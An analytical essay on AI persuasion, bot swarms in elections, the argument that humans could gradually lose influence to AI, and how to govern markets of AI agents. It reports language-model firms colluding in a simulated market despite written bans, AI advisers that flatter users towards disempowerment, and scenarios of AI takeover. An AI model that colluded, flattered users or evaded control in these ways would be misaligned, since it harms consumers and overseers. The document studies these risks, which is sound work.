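Conversations with AI can change people's minds in experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Discussing the theory with a chatbot reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This shows that AI persuasion can improve public debate by correcting false beliefs.

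Effects on support for candidates are smaller, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before real elections. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

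*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness much more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did, which weakens one reason to fear swarms of AI agents. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

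Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, while most voters scroll past political posts. If a swarm drew 1% of a million voters into conversation and switched the vote of one in twenty, it would switch 500 votes and move the margin by 0.1 percentage points. If it drew in 30%, the margin would move by 3 points. The effect on an election therefore depends at least as much on how many people agents can engage as on how well they argue.

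Past campaigns give good reason to doubt that this number will be large. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of Russia's Twitter operation around the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material. The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human-run campaigns were slow and expensive, and that AI can overcome these limits. Even if it can, cheaper posts do not by themselves reach people who weren't paying attention.

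Rival parties had not matched each other's use of AI by 2026, when Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI-generated advertisements in Deck's report. Sceptics can also argue that rivals will eventually adopt the same tools and cancel out any advantage. This may happen, but deception favours those willing to use it, because a group that refuses to invent supporters cannot answer a swarm with one of its own.

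Even swarms of equal size on both sides would do damage. If supporters of the cycle lane also ran 500 false accounts, 1,100 of the 2,000 accounts would favour it. The real majority of 60% would look like 55%, and half of the accounts Ana argued with would be false. She might reasonably stop believing any of them, including real neighbours whose complaints are true. People can also dismiss a genuine critic by calling her a bot.

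This harm to trust and shared knowledge is the best reply to the sceptics, because it can happen without anyone changing their vote. The election officials cited by Bode and Groome consider public trust their most valuable asset, so they worry about AI-generated material. False beliefs can also have serious effects outside elections. SINTEF's article describes how villagers in Peru held eight telecom technicians captive in 2020, when a theory that 5G antennas spread covid was circulating online. That theory spread without AI swarms, so swarms would worsen an existing problem.

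The harm may also reach people who are offline. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that internet users there include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose views then spread by radio and word of mouth. Listeners hear the claim from someone they trust and cannot see the original account's odd username or recent joining date, which might have made them suspicious.

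### Proof of personhood and platform liability

The experts in Gollwitzer's study rated none of 39 countermeasures as both effective and feasible. They considered proof of personhood and platform liability among the most effective, but rated both low in feasibility, more for political than technical reasons. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some of the reasons may be that politicians are often major sources of misleading material themselves, and that false accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring platforms revenue.

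Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a human, ideally one with no other account, without necessarily revealing who that person is. An organisation could check once that Ana is a real person and give her a cryptographic token. The platform could then confirm the token was valid without learning her name, and she could post under a pseudonym. If each person could have only one account, the firm that opposed the cycle lane would need 500 willing people to run 500 accounts.

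The system has drawbacks even if the cryptography works. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. A whistleblower who suspects that the organisation keeps a link between her token and her name may also stay silent, even though the system would have protected her. The system is riskiest where the government issues the tokens, because it could refuse them to its critics and create extra ones for its own agents.

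Proof of personhood is also weak against the mixed operations that seem most likely in the near future. A real person with a valid token can post whatever an AI writes, and the Russian research centre employed real people. The symbolic subscription fee that Schroeder and colleagues also suggest would deter pranksters more than well-funded groups. At €1 a month, the firm would pay €500 for its whole swarm.

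Platform liability would make a platform pay for harm that swarms do through its service. The case for it is the same as for holding Amazon responsible in the booksellers' case, since the platform can see patterns across accounts that no user can. But detectors make mistakes. Suppose a platform has a million human accounts and 10,000 swarm accounts, and its detector catches 90% of the swarm accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 9,000 swarm accounts and 10,000 human accounts.

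If a platform is penalised for every swarm account it misses but not for silencing real people, it will remove all 19,000 accounts. People who post under their own names can often prove who they are and get their accounts back, but a dissident would have to give up the anonymity that protects her. The law could reduce this harm by penalising platforms for failing to look for swarms or hear appeals, instead of for every account they miss. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to disclose when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

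Such rules depend on a government that wants platforms to find swarms, but sometimes the government is responsible for the false accounts. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended a network of accounts linked to the government, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook.

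## The argument that humans could gradually lose influence

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could happen without anyone trying to take that influence away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to keep them going. If AI takes over that work, they may stop serving people even if nobody decides that they should.

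Economic disempowerment can be relative, where people control a shrinking share of resources but may still grow richer, or absolute, where they can no longer reliably meet their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A temporary loss, such as when a country hands decisions to AI and takes them back after an election, is a much smaller problem.

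The table compares gradual disempowerment with three other things AI might bring about.

| Case | What happens | Who has influence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary automation | Machines take over some tasks, and people move to others | People, much as before |
| Rule by a few people | A small group uses AI to control everyone else | That group |
| Sudden takeover | AI systems seize control against human resistance | The AI systems |
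| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions come to need people less and less | No person has much |

Rule by a few people can start the same way as gradual disempowerment. If most people stop mattering to companies and governments, the owners of AI companies may gain the influence everyone else loses. Humanity as a whole is disempowered only if the owners eventually lose control too.

### The premises

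The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, attention and consent.
2. AI can replace people in each of these roles.
3. Competition rewards institutions that replace people.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

If all four are true, human influence could shrink until people cannot recover it, without any AI system seeking power.

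The first premise covers the deliberate control people have over institutions when they vote or choose what to buy, and also the influence they have because institutions depend on them. An employer who treats staff badly may lose them, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey.

Under the fourth premise, a loss of human influence in one area could spread to others. Companies that earn more can spend more on lobbying and on shaping what people read. What people read affects what they ask of their government, which writes the rules companies follow. Kulveit and colleagues add that these systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

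### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose Ana's country collects €100 billion a year, mostly by taxing wages. Twenty years later, AI does most of the paid work, and the country collects €200 billion, nearly all of it from ten AI companies of equal size.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxes on wages | €80 billion | €10 billion |
| Taxes on the ten companies | €20 billion | €190 billion |
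| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers emigrate | 8% | 0.5% |
| Revenue lost if one company leaves | 2% | 9.5% |

The government has twice as much money, so it could treat Ana better than ever. But it now has much less to fear from losing workers and much more to fear from losing a company. It also has less financial reason to spend on schools. If a year of schooling costs €10,000 and later brings in €15,000 in wage taxes, a finance minister will fund it even without caring about children. If it brings in only €1,000, schools depend on voters who insist on them. Suppose one of the companies threatens to leave, and the government cuts that company's tax. The minister shortens schooling only to balance the budget, but the next generation then finds it harder to follow what the government does and relies more on AI to explain it.

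*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares states that could come to rely on AI instead of their citizens' work with rentier states, which earn most of their income from resources such as oil and so have less reason to look after their people. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia spends generously on its citizens but gives them little political say, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute. Norway is also rich in oil, yet it is one of the world's most democratic countries, though it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. The comparison suggests that governments can more easily ignore people when their revenue doesn't depend on workers, and that strong institutions can resist this.

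The paper's proposed remedy is for governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax could pay for schools and benefits, but it would not restore Ana's bargaining power, because the money would still come from the companies.

### The production web

Andrew Critch described a similar process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that rely on it close deals faster, so their rivals must adopt it or fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they can run together without anyone else. Critch calls this network a production web.

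At first, people benefit because goods are cheap and the workers whom the companies replace get generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and it is hard to show in court that companies with such low prices are harming consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

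Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with loose rules attract business from countries with strict ones. The ending stays the same because competition favours faster production, whoever provides it. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so changing the whole group's mind may be easier than stopping one person.

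No single agent in the story needs to be misaligned with its principal. For example, a steel company wants to sell more steel, and its software does that. A company that holds back loses business to competitors that don't, just as a restrained agent loses users to selfish ones. However, Critch makes the companies' goals opaque even to their own boards, so his version includes some misalignment as well as competition.

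How fast this happens depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose AI-run companies start with 1% of the economy and grow by 30% a year, while human-run companies grow by 5%. Each group has half the economy after about 22 years. By then the human-run companies have nearly tripled in size, so their owners may see no reason to object. If the AI-run companies grow by only 10% a year, reaching half takes about 99 years.

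The last step of the story is the least convincing. Companies have shareholders who also need drinking water, and a company could be just as automated yet serve them faithfully and avoid poisoning them. The owners of one steelworks might accept pollution that mostly harms other people, as each booking agent's principal accepted the delays. But when everyone's life is at stake, people have a very strong reason to agree on a limit, and the story holds only if they fail to do so for years.

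### Wages and property

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would therefore lose economic power. If people own every company, all income still goes to people, whether labour's share of it is 60% or zero. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, those wages might stay low because companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI, and governments could tax the wages. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated but to remain in human hands.

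Ownership matters a great deal across the economic models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) works through several scenarios. If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its earlier level. If AI systems control their own earnings, economic growth accelerates, but humans' share of the economy gradually vanishes. In the scenarios before that one, the paper assumes that human-owned companies receive the proceeds.

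Jan Kulveit replied in the discussion under Davidson's post that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. People who live on wages can withdraw their work if the state stops protecting them, but people who live on dividends can only ask for protection. Davidson answered that everyone already depends on the state to protect wages and savings. That is true, but the state also depends on its workers, and that dependence would disappear.

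A related objection is that past machines made people better off. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces labour's share of income if it can replace labour fairly easily, but wages fall only if it can do so very easily. Between these two thresholds, wages rise while labour's share falls. For example, if output doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share drops from 60% to 40%, total wages rise from 60 to 80. Rising wages would therefore be evidence against absolute but not relative disempowerment. Past machines also left plenty of work that only people could do, whereas the second premise is that AI eventually will not.

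### Votes

Pensioners are a useful test of the first premise. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to grow old. So governments do help people whose work they don't need. But pensioners live among workers who share their long-term interests, and no country has yet consisted almost entirely of pensioners.

Davidson thinks people with formal power would keep it. Kulveit doubts that formal power always remains real power. He notes that the British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Parliament's side executed Charles I, and that James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament. On this reading, the example fits a violent takeover better than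 a gradual loss of power.

AI could threaten the vote more directly by replacing the people who put election results into effect. A government that ignores an election today needs police, soldiers and clerks to go along with it, and some may refuse. If AI systems do those jobs, much depends on whom they obey. Kulveit argues that if they are loyal to the state as an institution, human leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they are loyal to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship. A third possibility is to build them to obey the constitution and the courts, but then someone has to check that they do.

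### Warnings and agreements

Davidson also argues that truthful AI advisers would tell people that they were losing control. Only a few people would have to act, since a few countries and companies lead in AI. They meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, as it does for the lamp shops. He guesses that everyone losing power after developers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

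He then tries to make the opposing case, and finds it more convincing than he expected. People may prefer advisers who tell them their choices are fine, and companies will sell what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Besides the high user ratings for risky conversations, they found that an AI model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred an answer more likely to disempower the user.

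Before one country relies on another's AI to uphold an agreement between them, it would want to inspect how the developers trained that AI. The other country may refuse, because the inspection could reveal valuable secrets. Davidson still thinks the leaders would probably find a way to cooperate, since they would not want to lose their power.

Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much leaders control. In his view, the person in charge of a large company or state often serves it more than they direct it. A chief executive who slows automation to keep people in control may lose the job to someone who won't slow it. This is plausible for a company with impatient shareholders, but less so for a dictator or a founder who controls the votes. The premises therefore give better support to the claim that most people could lose influence than to the claim that everyone could.

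### Resistance

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby, but leave out feedback that counteracts the decline, such as strikes, protest movements and new laws. People also react to what they expect, so fear of losing control to AI could cause serious conflict before AI is capable of taking over much, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

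This criticism is fair if the argument is a forecast, but it matters less if the argument is a warning, since a warning is meant to provoke resistance. Resistance would also work better early, because a general strike threatens a government much more when 80% of its revenue comes from taxes on wages than when 5% does. A gradual process does give people time to understand the problem and respond, as Davidson expects, but their leverage would shrink as the evidence became clearer.

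Culture may affect whether people want to resist at all. Davidson argues that as long as people have the money, they decide which films, news and ideas succeed. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, and that wealth is a poor defence. He says that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence American political debate and even Elon Musk. A participant in the discussion suggested that quality might protect people. If content that favours human interests needs only 1% of the budget to be as engaging as the rest, people who prefer it can choose it. That seems plausible for entertainment, but people cannot easily choose between descriptions of a tax law they have not read.

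### Whether losing influence would be bad

Davidson thinks it could be a mistake to withhold decisions from AI that is more competent than people and shares their aims. Patients give up control to surgeons for the same reason. But a patient can choose another surgeon next time, while a society that can't regain control has to be right about the AI's aims before handing it over.

Matthew Barnett goes further in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper and asks whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But aristocrats lost it to other people, whose lives mattered as much as theirs and who had been shut out of power. The comparison works only if the AI systems that gain influence also have interests, which nobody has established. It also fails for absolute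 disempowerment, since most aristocrats did not go hungry.

### What the evidence could show

So far, researchers have mostly modelled the process and measured small parts of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) simulates institutions that lose their capacity to act and estimates when the loss becomes irreversible. Its rates of decline come from other literature, so the estimates depend on how closely those cases resemble this one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military AI, and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

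The economy still depends heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US income at about 60% and household consumption at about 70% of output. If households cut their spending by a tenth, companies would lose sales worth 7% of output. In a production web where households bought only 10% of output, the same cut would lose them sales worth only 1%.

AI also appears to be taking over some decision-making work. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees moved into supervisory roles. JPMorgan uses an AI platform for advice on shareholder votes. In both cases, people still supervise or decide. The argument depends on how often they overrule the AI, which neither example shows.

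Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. They also suggest that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone long before AI works by itself. If people working with AI produce work that fits human values less well, human influence could start to decline even while a person still signs off on all of it.

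Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each part of society. The table pairs some of them with results that would count against the argument.

| Area | What to measure | What would count against the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Labour's share of income, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes | AI does much more of the work, but labour's share holds steady |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI makes | AI makes most of the content, but people's values change no faster than before |
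| State | The complexity of laws, and how far votes affect policy | Taxes on wages shrink, but policy still follows ordinary voters |

No single indicator is enough. Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fall would matter less in a country where most people own shares in AI companies. The result for the state would be the most informative, because it tests the first premise directly. Researchers could study this before the whole world automates, since some countries and regions will depend on AI companies for revenue sooner than others.

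The argument would also be weaker if institutions regularly took decisions back from AI when people objected. The Arbitrum organisation did so on a small scale when it cut the voting power of the pool that used agents, but no rival stood to gain from that decision. A company that gave jobs back to people while its competitors did not would be a harder test of the third premise.

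## Who should make and enforce the rules between agents

Suppose Ana pays €380 for a bicycle that would have cost her €340 a year earlier. Sellers' agents on three marketplaces have come to ignore opening offers below 90% of the asking price, so her agent had to start high. The sellers use agents from several suppliers, and nobody chose this convention. Ana wants her €40 back and wants the convention to end before she buys another bicycle. Baronchelli asks whether a person in her position can reach someone with the authority to fix the problem.

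Governing a market of agents takes four powers: setting the terms of dealing, admitting agents and excluding those that break the terms, watching the market and enforcing the terms, and hearing complaints. The terms might, for example, require sellers' agents to answer every offer above 80% of the asking price. Any one of these powers does little for Ana without the others. An ombudsman cannot tell that she paid too much without seeing what other buyers paid, and even with that information cannot order a refund if no rule forbids what the sellers' agents did.

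### Four designs

Bariach and Law compare today's agents to people in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where no common power restrains anyone. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who holds every power, because he thought divided powers destroy one another. The equivalent for agents would be a single marketplace or public authority that governs all of them. Ana would have one place to complain, and the operator could see every offer.

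But suppose the operator is a company that takes a 5% commission. It earns €19 on a €380 bicycle and €17 on a €340 one, so on a million sales a year the convention earns it an extra €2 million. The company would be judging a complaint about terms it profits from, and Ana could not take her business elsewhere. A public authority would not have this motive, but it could shut out the agents of people it dislikes, and nobody could overrule it.

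Baronchelli expects a few platforms, rather than a single authority, to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Each of Ana's three marketplaces could then truthfully tell her that its sellers are no stricter than the others'. If only one marketplace banned the convention, it might lose sellers to the other two.

Baronchelli prefers to divide power among institutions, as in financial markets. In the US stock market, exchanges write trading rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers control who can trade and must check orders before they reach an exchange. Regulators can follow orders across exchanges through a shared audit trail, and investors can take disputes with their brokers to arbitration.

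This model is best at monitoring and handles complaints least well. Arbitrators can hear a claim against a broker who cheated a client, but not one about a price that resulted from the whole market's trading. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled only trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge, so someone who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back.

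In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a layer of markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies as designed or accidental, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and effects pass between them and the human economy. They expect the current path to lead to an accidental and highly permeable one. Ana's bicycle market fits that description, since nobody planned how the agents would bargain and the result comes out of her bank account.

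A completely sealed economy, in which agents trade tokens that buy nothing outside it, would keep Ana from being overcharged, but she also couldn't buy a bicycle through it. Designers therefore have to decide what can pass between the agents' economy and the outside one. For instance, they could limit how much money leaves the agents' market each day, so that people have time to notice a problem. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for scarce resources. In a ticket sale, this would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, though people with better agents would still spend the currency more wisely. The two dimensions help to predict how far a harm will spread, but they don't determine who should hear Ana's complaint.

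Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, relies less on central rules. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can bargain their way out of many harms if bargaining costs little, and Krier expects personal agents to make it very cheap. In the earlier booking website example, one principal gains 2.5 units from running a batch of searches, while the other nine lose 4.5 between them. If the nine together pay that principal 3 units not to run the batch, the principal is better off, and each of the nine pays a third of a unit to avoid losing half a unit.

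Krier's design still needs a basic legal order. If people are paid to hold back, they have a reason to threaten to run batches they never wanted to run. The law must also decide who has to pay whom, because a principal with a right to an uncongested website would not have to pay others to hold back.

Bargaining also does little to help Ana. The sellers gain the €40 that she loses, so they would want at least €40 to give up the convention, and buyers would gain nothing by paying it. Both sides could gain from a deal only on the sales that the convention prevents altogether. Bargaining, when it is easy, can therefore remove waste such as these lost sales, but it will not undo a transfer from one group to another.

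| Design | Sets the terms | Admits agents | Watches and enforces | Hears Ana's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single platform or authority | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Several separate platforms | Each platform | Each platform | Each platform, on its own site | Nobody, for the market as a whole |
| Divided powers | Marketplaces, under a regulator | Supervised intermediaries | A regulator that sees all marketplaces | An independent tribunal |
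| Designed sandbox economy | Its designers | Its designers, who also control the border | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| Bargaining under a basic legal order | The parties, within the law | Each party, for itself | Mainly the courts | The courts |

### The tools and how they work

Every design in the table needs technical tools, and an agent identifier is the most basic. The agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A register links the public key to the agent's developer and operator, so people know whom to contact or sue. Proof of personhood cannot replace an identifier, because it does not show which agent is acting.

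Authenticated delegation lets an agent prove that it has its principal's permission. Pattison and colleagues point to proposals that extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Ana would log in to a service she trusts, which would issue her agent a signed token. The token might allow it to buy one bicycle for up to €400 before Friday. A marketplace could check the token without seeing Ana's password, and Ana could cancel it. But the token shows only that the agent stayed within its authority, which it did when it paid €380.

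Logs let people reconstruct what happened. In an append-only log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. This reveals later changes, but it cannot guarantee that entries were true or complete when the agent made them. Ana's own log would show a normal negotiation. Someone would have to compare thousands of logs from all three marketplaces to find the convention.

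When actions can be reversed, people have time to act on what they find in the logs. A marketplace could hold Ana's payment for two days before passing it to the seller. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, though only when the seller is a business. Reversal gets harder as deals build on each other. If Ben's agent has already spent Ana's money on another bicycle, undoing her purchase means undoing his too, or leaving him short of money.

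A circuit breaker pauses activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. The SIPRI essay notes that AI developers already use circuit breakers that call in a human, but mostly to monitor a single company's agents. A rule freezing any price that doubled within a week would have stopped the booksellers' spiral on about the third day, at under $300. It would not have stopped the convention that cost Ana €40, because a steady price would not trigger it.

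Developers might catch such a convention in advance by putting agents from several companies into a shared test market, running thousands of negotiations and seeing what habits form. The SIPRI essay says that no framework requires or enables developers to do this with each other's agents. It proposes neutral test environments, which the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes or an industry body could coordinate. The tests would have to include many agents, because the convention that agents settle on can depend on the size of the group.

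### Rules with sanctions against written instructions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested whether enforcement adds anything beyond telling agents how to behave. In their simulated market, two firms run by language models decide how much of two products to make. They compared a market without rules, one in which each firm's instructions banned collusion, and one with public rules and sanctions. They ran each version 90 times, with three models playing against copies of themselves and against one another.

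In the version with sanctions, an ordinary program checked the public record for signs of collusion, such as each product ending up with one firm. A firm that the program flagged got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. Firms that changed their behavior could earn credits against their fines. Before each round, both firms read a notice of their current status and how to recover.

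The fines are based on the idea that a penalty deters a self-interested firm if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the detector catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least $400.

| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
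| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairings of models. With GPT-5 Mini, the score was higher under the written ban than without rules (3.60 against 2.93). These results are good evidence against relying on instructions alone, at least when the instructions conflict with a profit motive.

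The evidence that sanctions made the firms compete is weaker. The researchers calculated the collusion score from how concentrated and specialised production was, and the detector punished firms for the same two things. A firm could therefore improve its score by spreading its production without competing any harder. Lower profits aren't clear evidence of competition either, because they partly reflect the fines. The firms also kept breaking the rules, with an average of nearly five fines per run. Some of the improvement may come from feedback rather than penalties, because the firms received notices every round on how they were doing.

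Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a market of two firms is very simple and that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The experiment also covers only two of the four powers, setting terms and enforcing them. A fined firm could not appeal, and customers like Ana could not complain or receive any of the money.

### Who may send an agent where

Ana's agent can compare prices on the three marketplaces only if they let it in. Marketplaces that choose which agents to admit therefore also affect who can watch the market. If they block buyers' agents, a bad convention is harder to discover.

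Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for agents' access to services. The first is delegation, which means that a person who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. The second is transparency, which requires platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves. The third is proportional restriction, which allows a platform to limit agents only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive means that works. A platform can justify limits that prevent fraud, manage server load or protect forums meant for humans, but not limits that keep customers locked in.

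Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. Under the principles, a marketplace could respond by limiting requests or charging a fee, but it could not ban agents if those measures would be enough.

The case for delegation rests partly on the claim that an agent gets nothing for itself, unlike a friend who borrows a subscription. This is true of the agent, but the company behind it may earn commissions or collect data. Pattison and colleagues would say that collecting training data exceeds what the user authorised. Commissions are harder to judge, because a user may accept them in exchange for a free agent.

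Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested this power in court. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026, Amazon won an order keeping the assistant out of customers' accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that a federal appeals court lifted the order on August 4. US hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool.

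The judges relied on how the software works. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, and its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The judges did not consider this entry into Amazon's computers, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits Amazon directly from its developer's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

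Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of September 21, in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Shoppers saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon can no longer rely on hacking law against agents like Comet's, but it can still use its terms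 and technical barriers to decide which agents to admit.

Some of Amazon's objections to Muse would be valid under the three principles. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself, which would breach the transparency principle. It also says Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse cannot see passwords. A delegation token would avoid the problem without a ban. Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised recommendations is much weaker, because a shopper may want an agent in order to avoid them.

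Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a service that sells Amazon's goods in its own shop better than one that orders through the shopper's existing Amazon account.

### What the law covers

US law has long recognised deals between software agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. It also lets an individual escape the effects of some mistakes made when dealing with another party's software, such as typing the wrong quantity, if the software gave no chance to correct them. This protection applies to the individual's own mistakes, so it probably would not cover a mistake by Ana's agent.

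The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use and has no separate rules for agents. Developers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but they don't have to make sure that other agents know. For high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, the Act requires logs and human oversight, and it gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation from the employer. If five employers used the same model to reject the same person, that person could ask each of them for an explanation, but none of them would have to examine the pattern. The high-risk list does not include setting prices for goods such as bicycles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

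The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models comes closer, because developers who follow it consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. But a developer can do this with its own model alone, so the code does not provide for the joint testing that the SIPRI essay describes as missing.

Competition law in the EU and the US prohibits agreements to fix prices, but generally not similar prices that firms reach separately. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that several firms share, but it also applies mainly when the algorithms are part of an agreement. If the sellers' agents in Ana's case each ignore low offers out of habit, the sellers have probably broken no law that an agency could enforce.

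Some authorities can act without finding that anyone broke the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if its features harm competition, and Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. These authorities come closer than other existing institutions to what Ana needs, but they were built for slow inquiries into a few industries, and a convention among agents may change before an inquiry ends.

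Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deceptive for a platform to secretly block agents while letting customers believe their agents can use it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also deals with access. Neither approach would affect the price Ana paid.

Technical standards mostly cover identity and communication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different companies a common way to describe their skills and exchange tasks. Standards like these could help an investigator collect comparable records from the three marketplaces, but they do not determine who may demand the records or what counts as an unfair term.

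### Trade-offs between the designs

Tracing agents can expose the people behind them. An agent that reads about an illness or contacts a journalist should not have to announce whom it works for. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could act anonymously, the agent should carry a token that shows someone has authorised it, but not who. The token's issuer could keep the name sealed unless a court orders its release, though users would have to trust the issuer.

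How closely agents are traced to their owners should depend on the harm. An investigator needs offers and prices to detect Ana's convention, but no names. A marketplace needs to know which agents share an owner to detect one person running 500 of them. Giving each owner a different pseudonym on each marketplace, shared by all their agents there, would reveal this. Only a claim for compensation requires the owner's real name.

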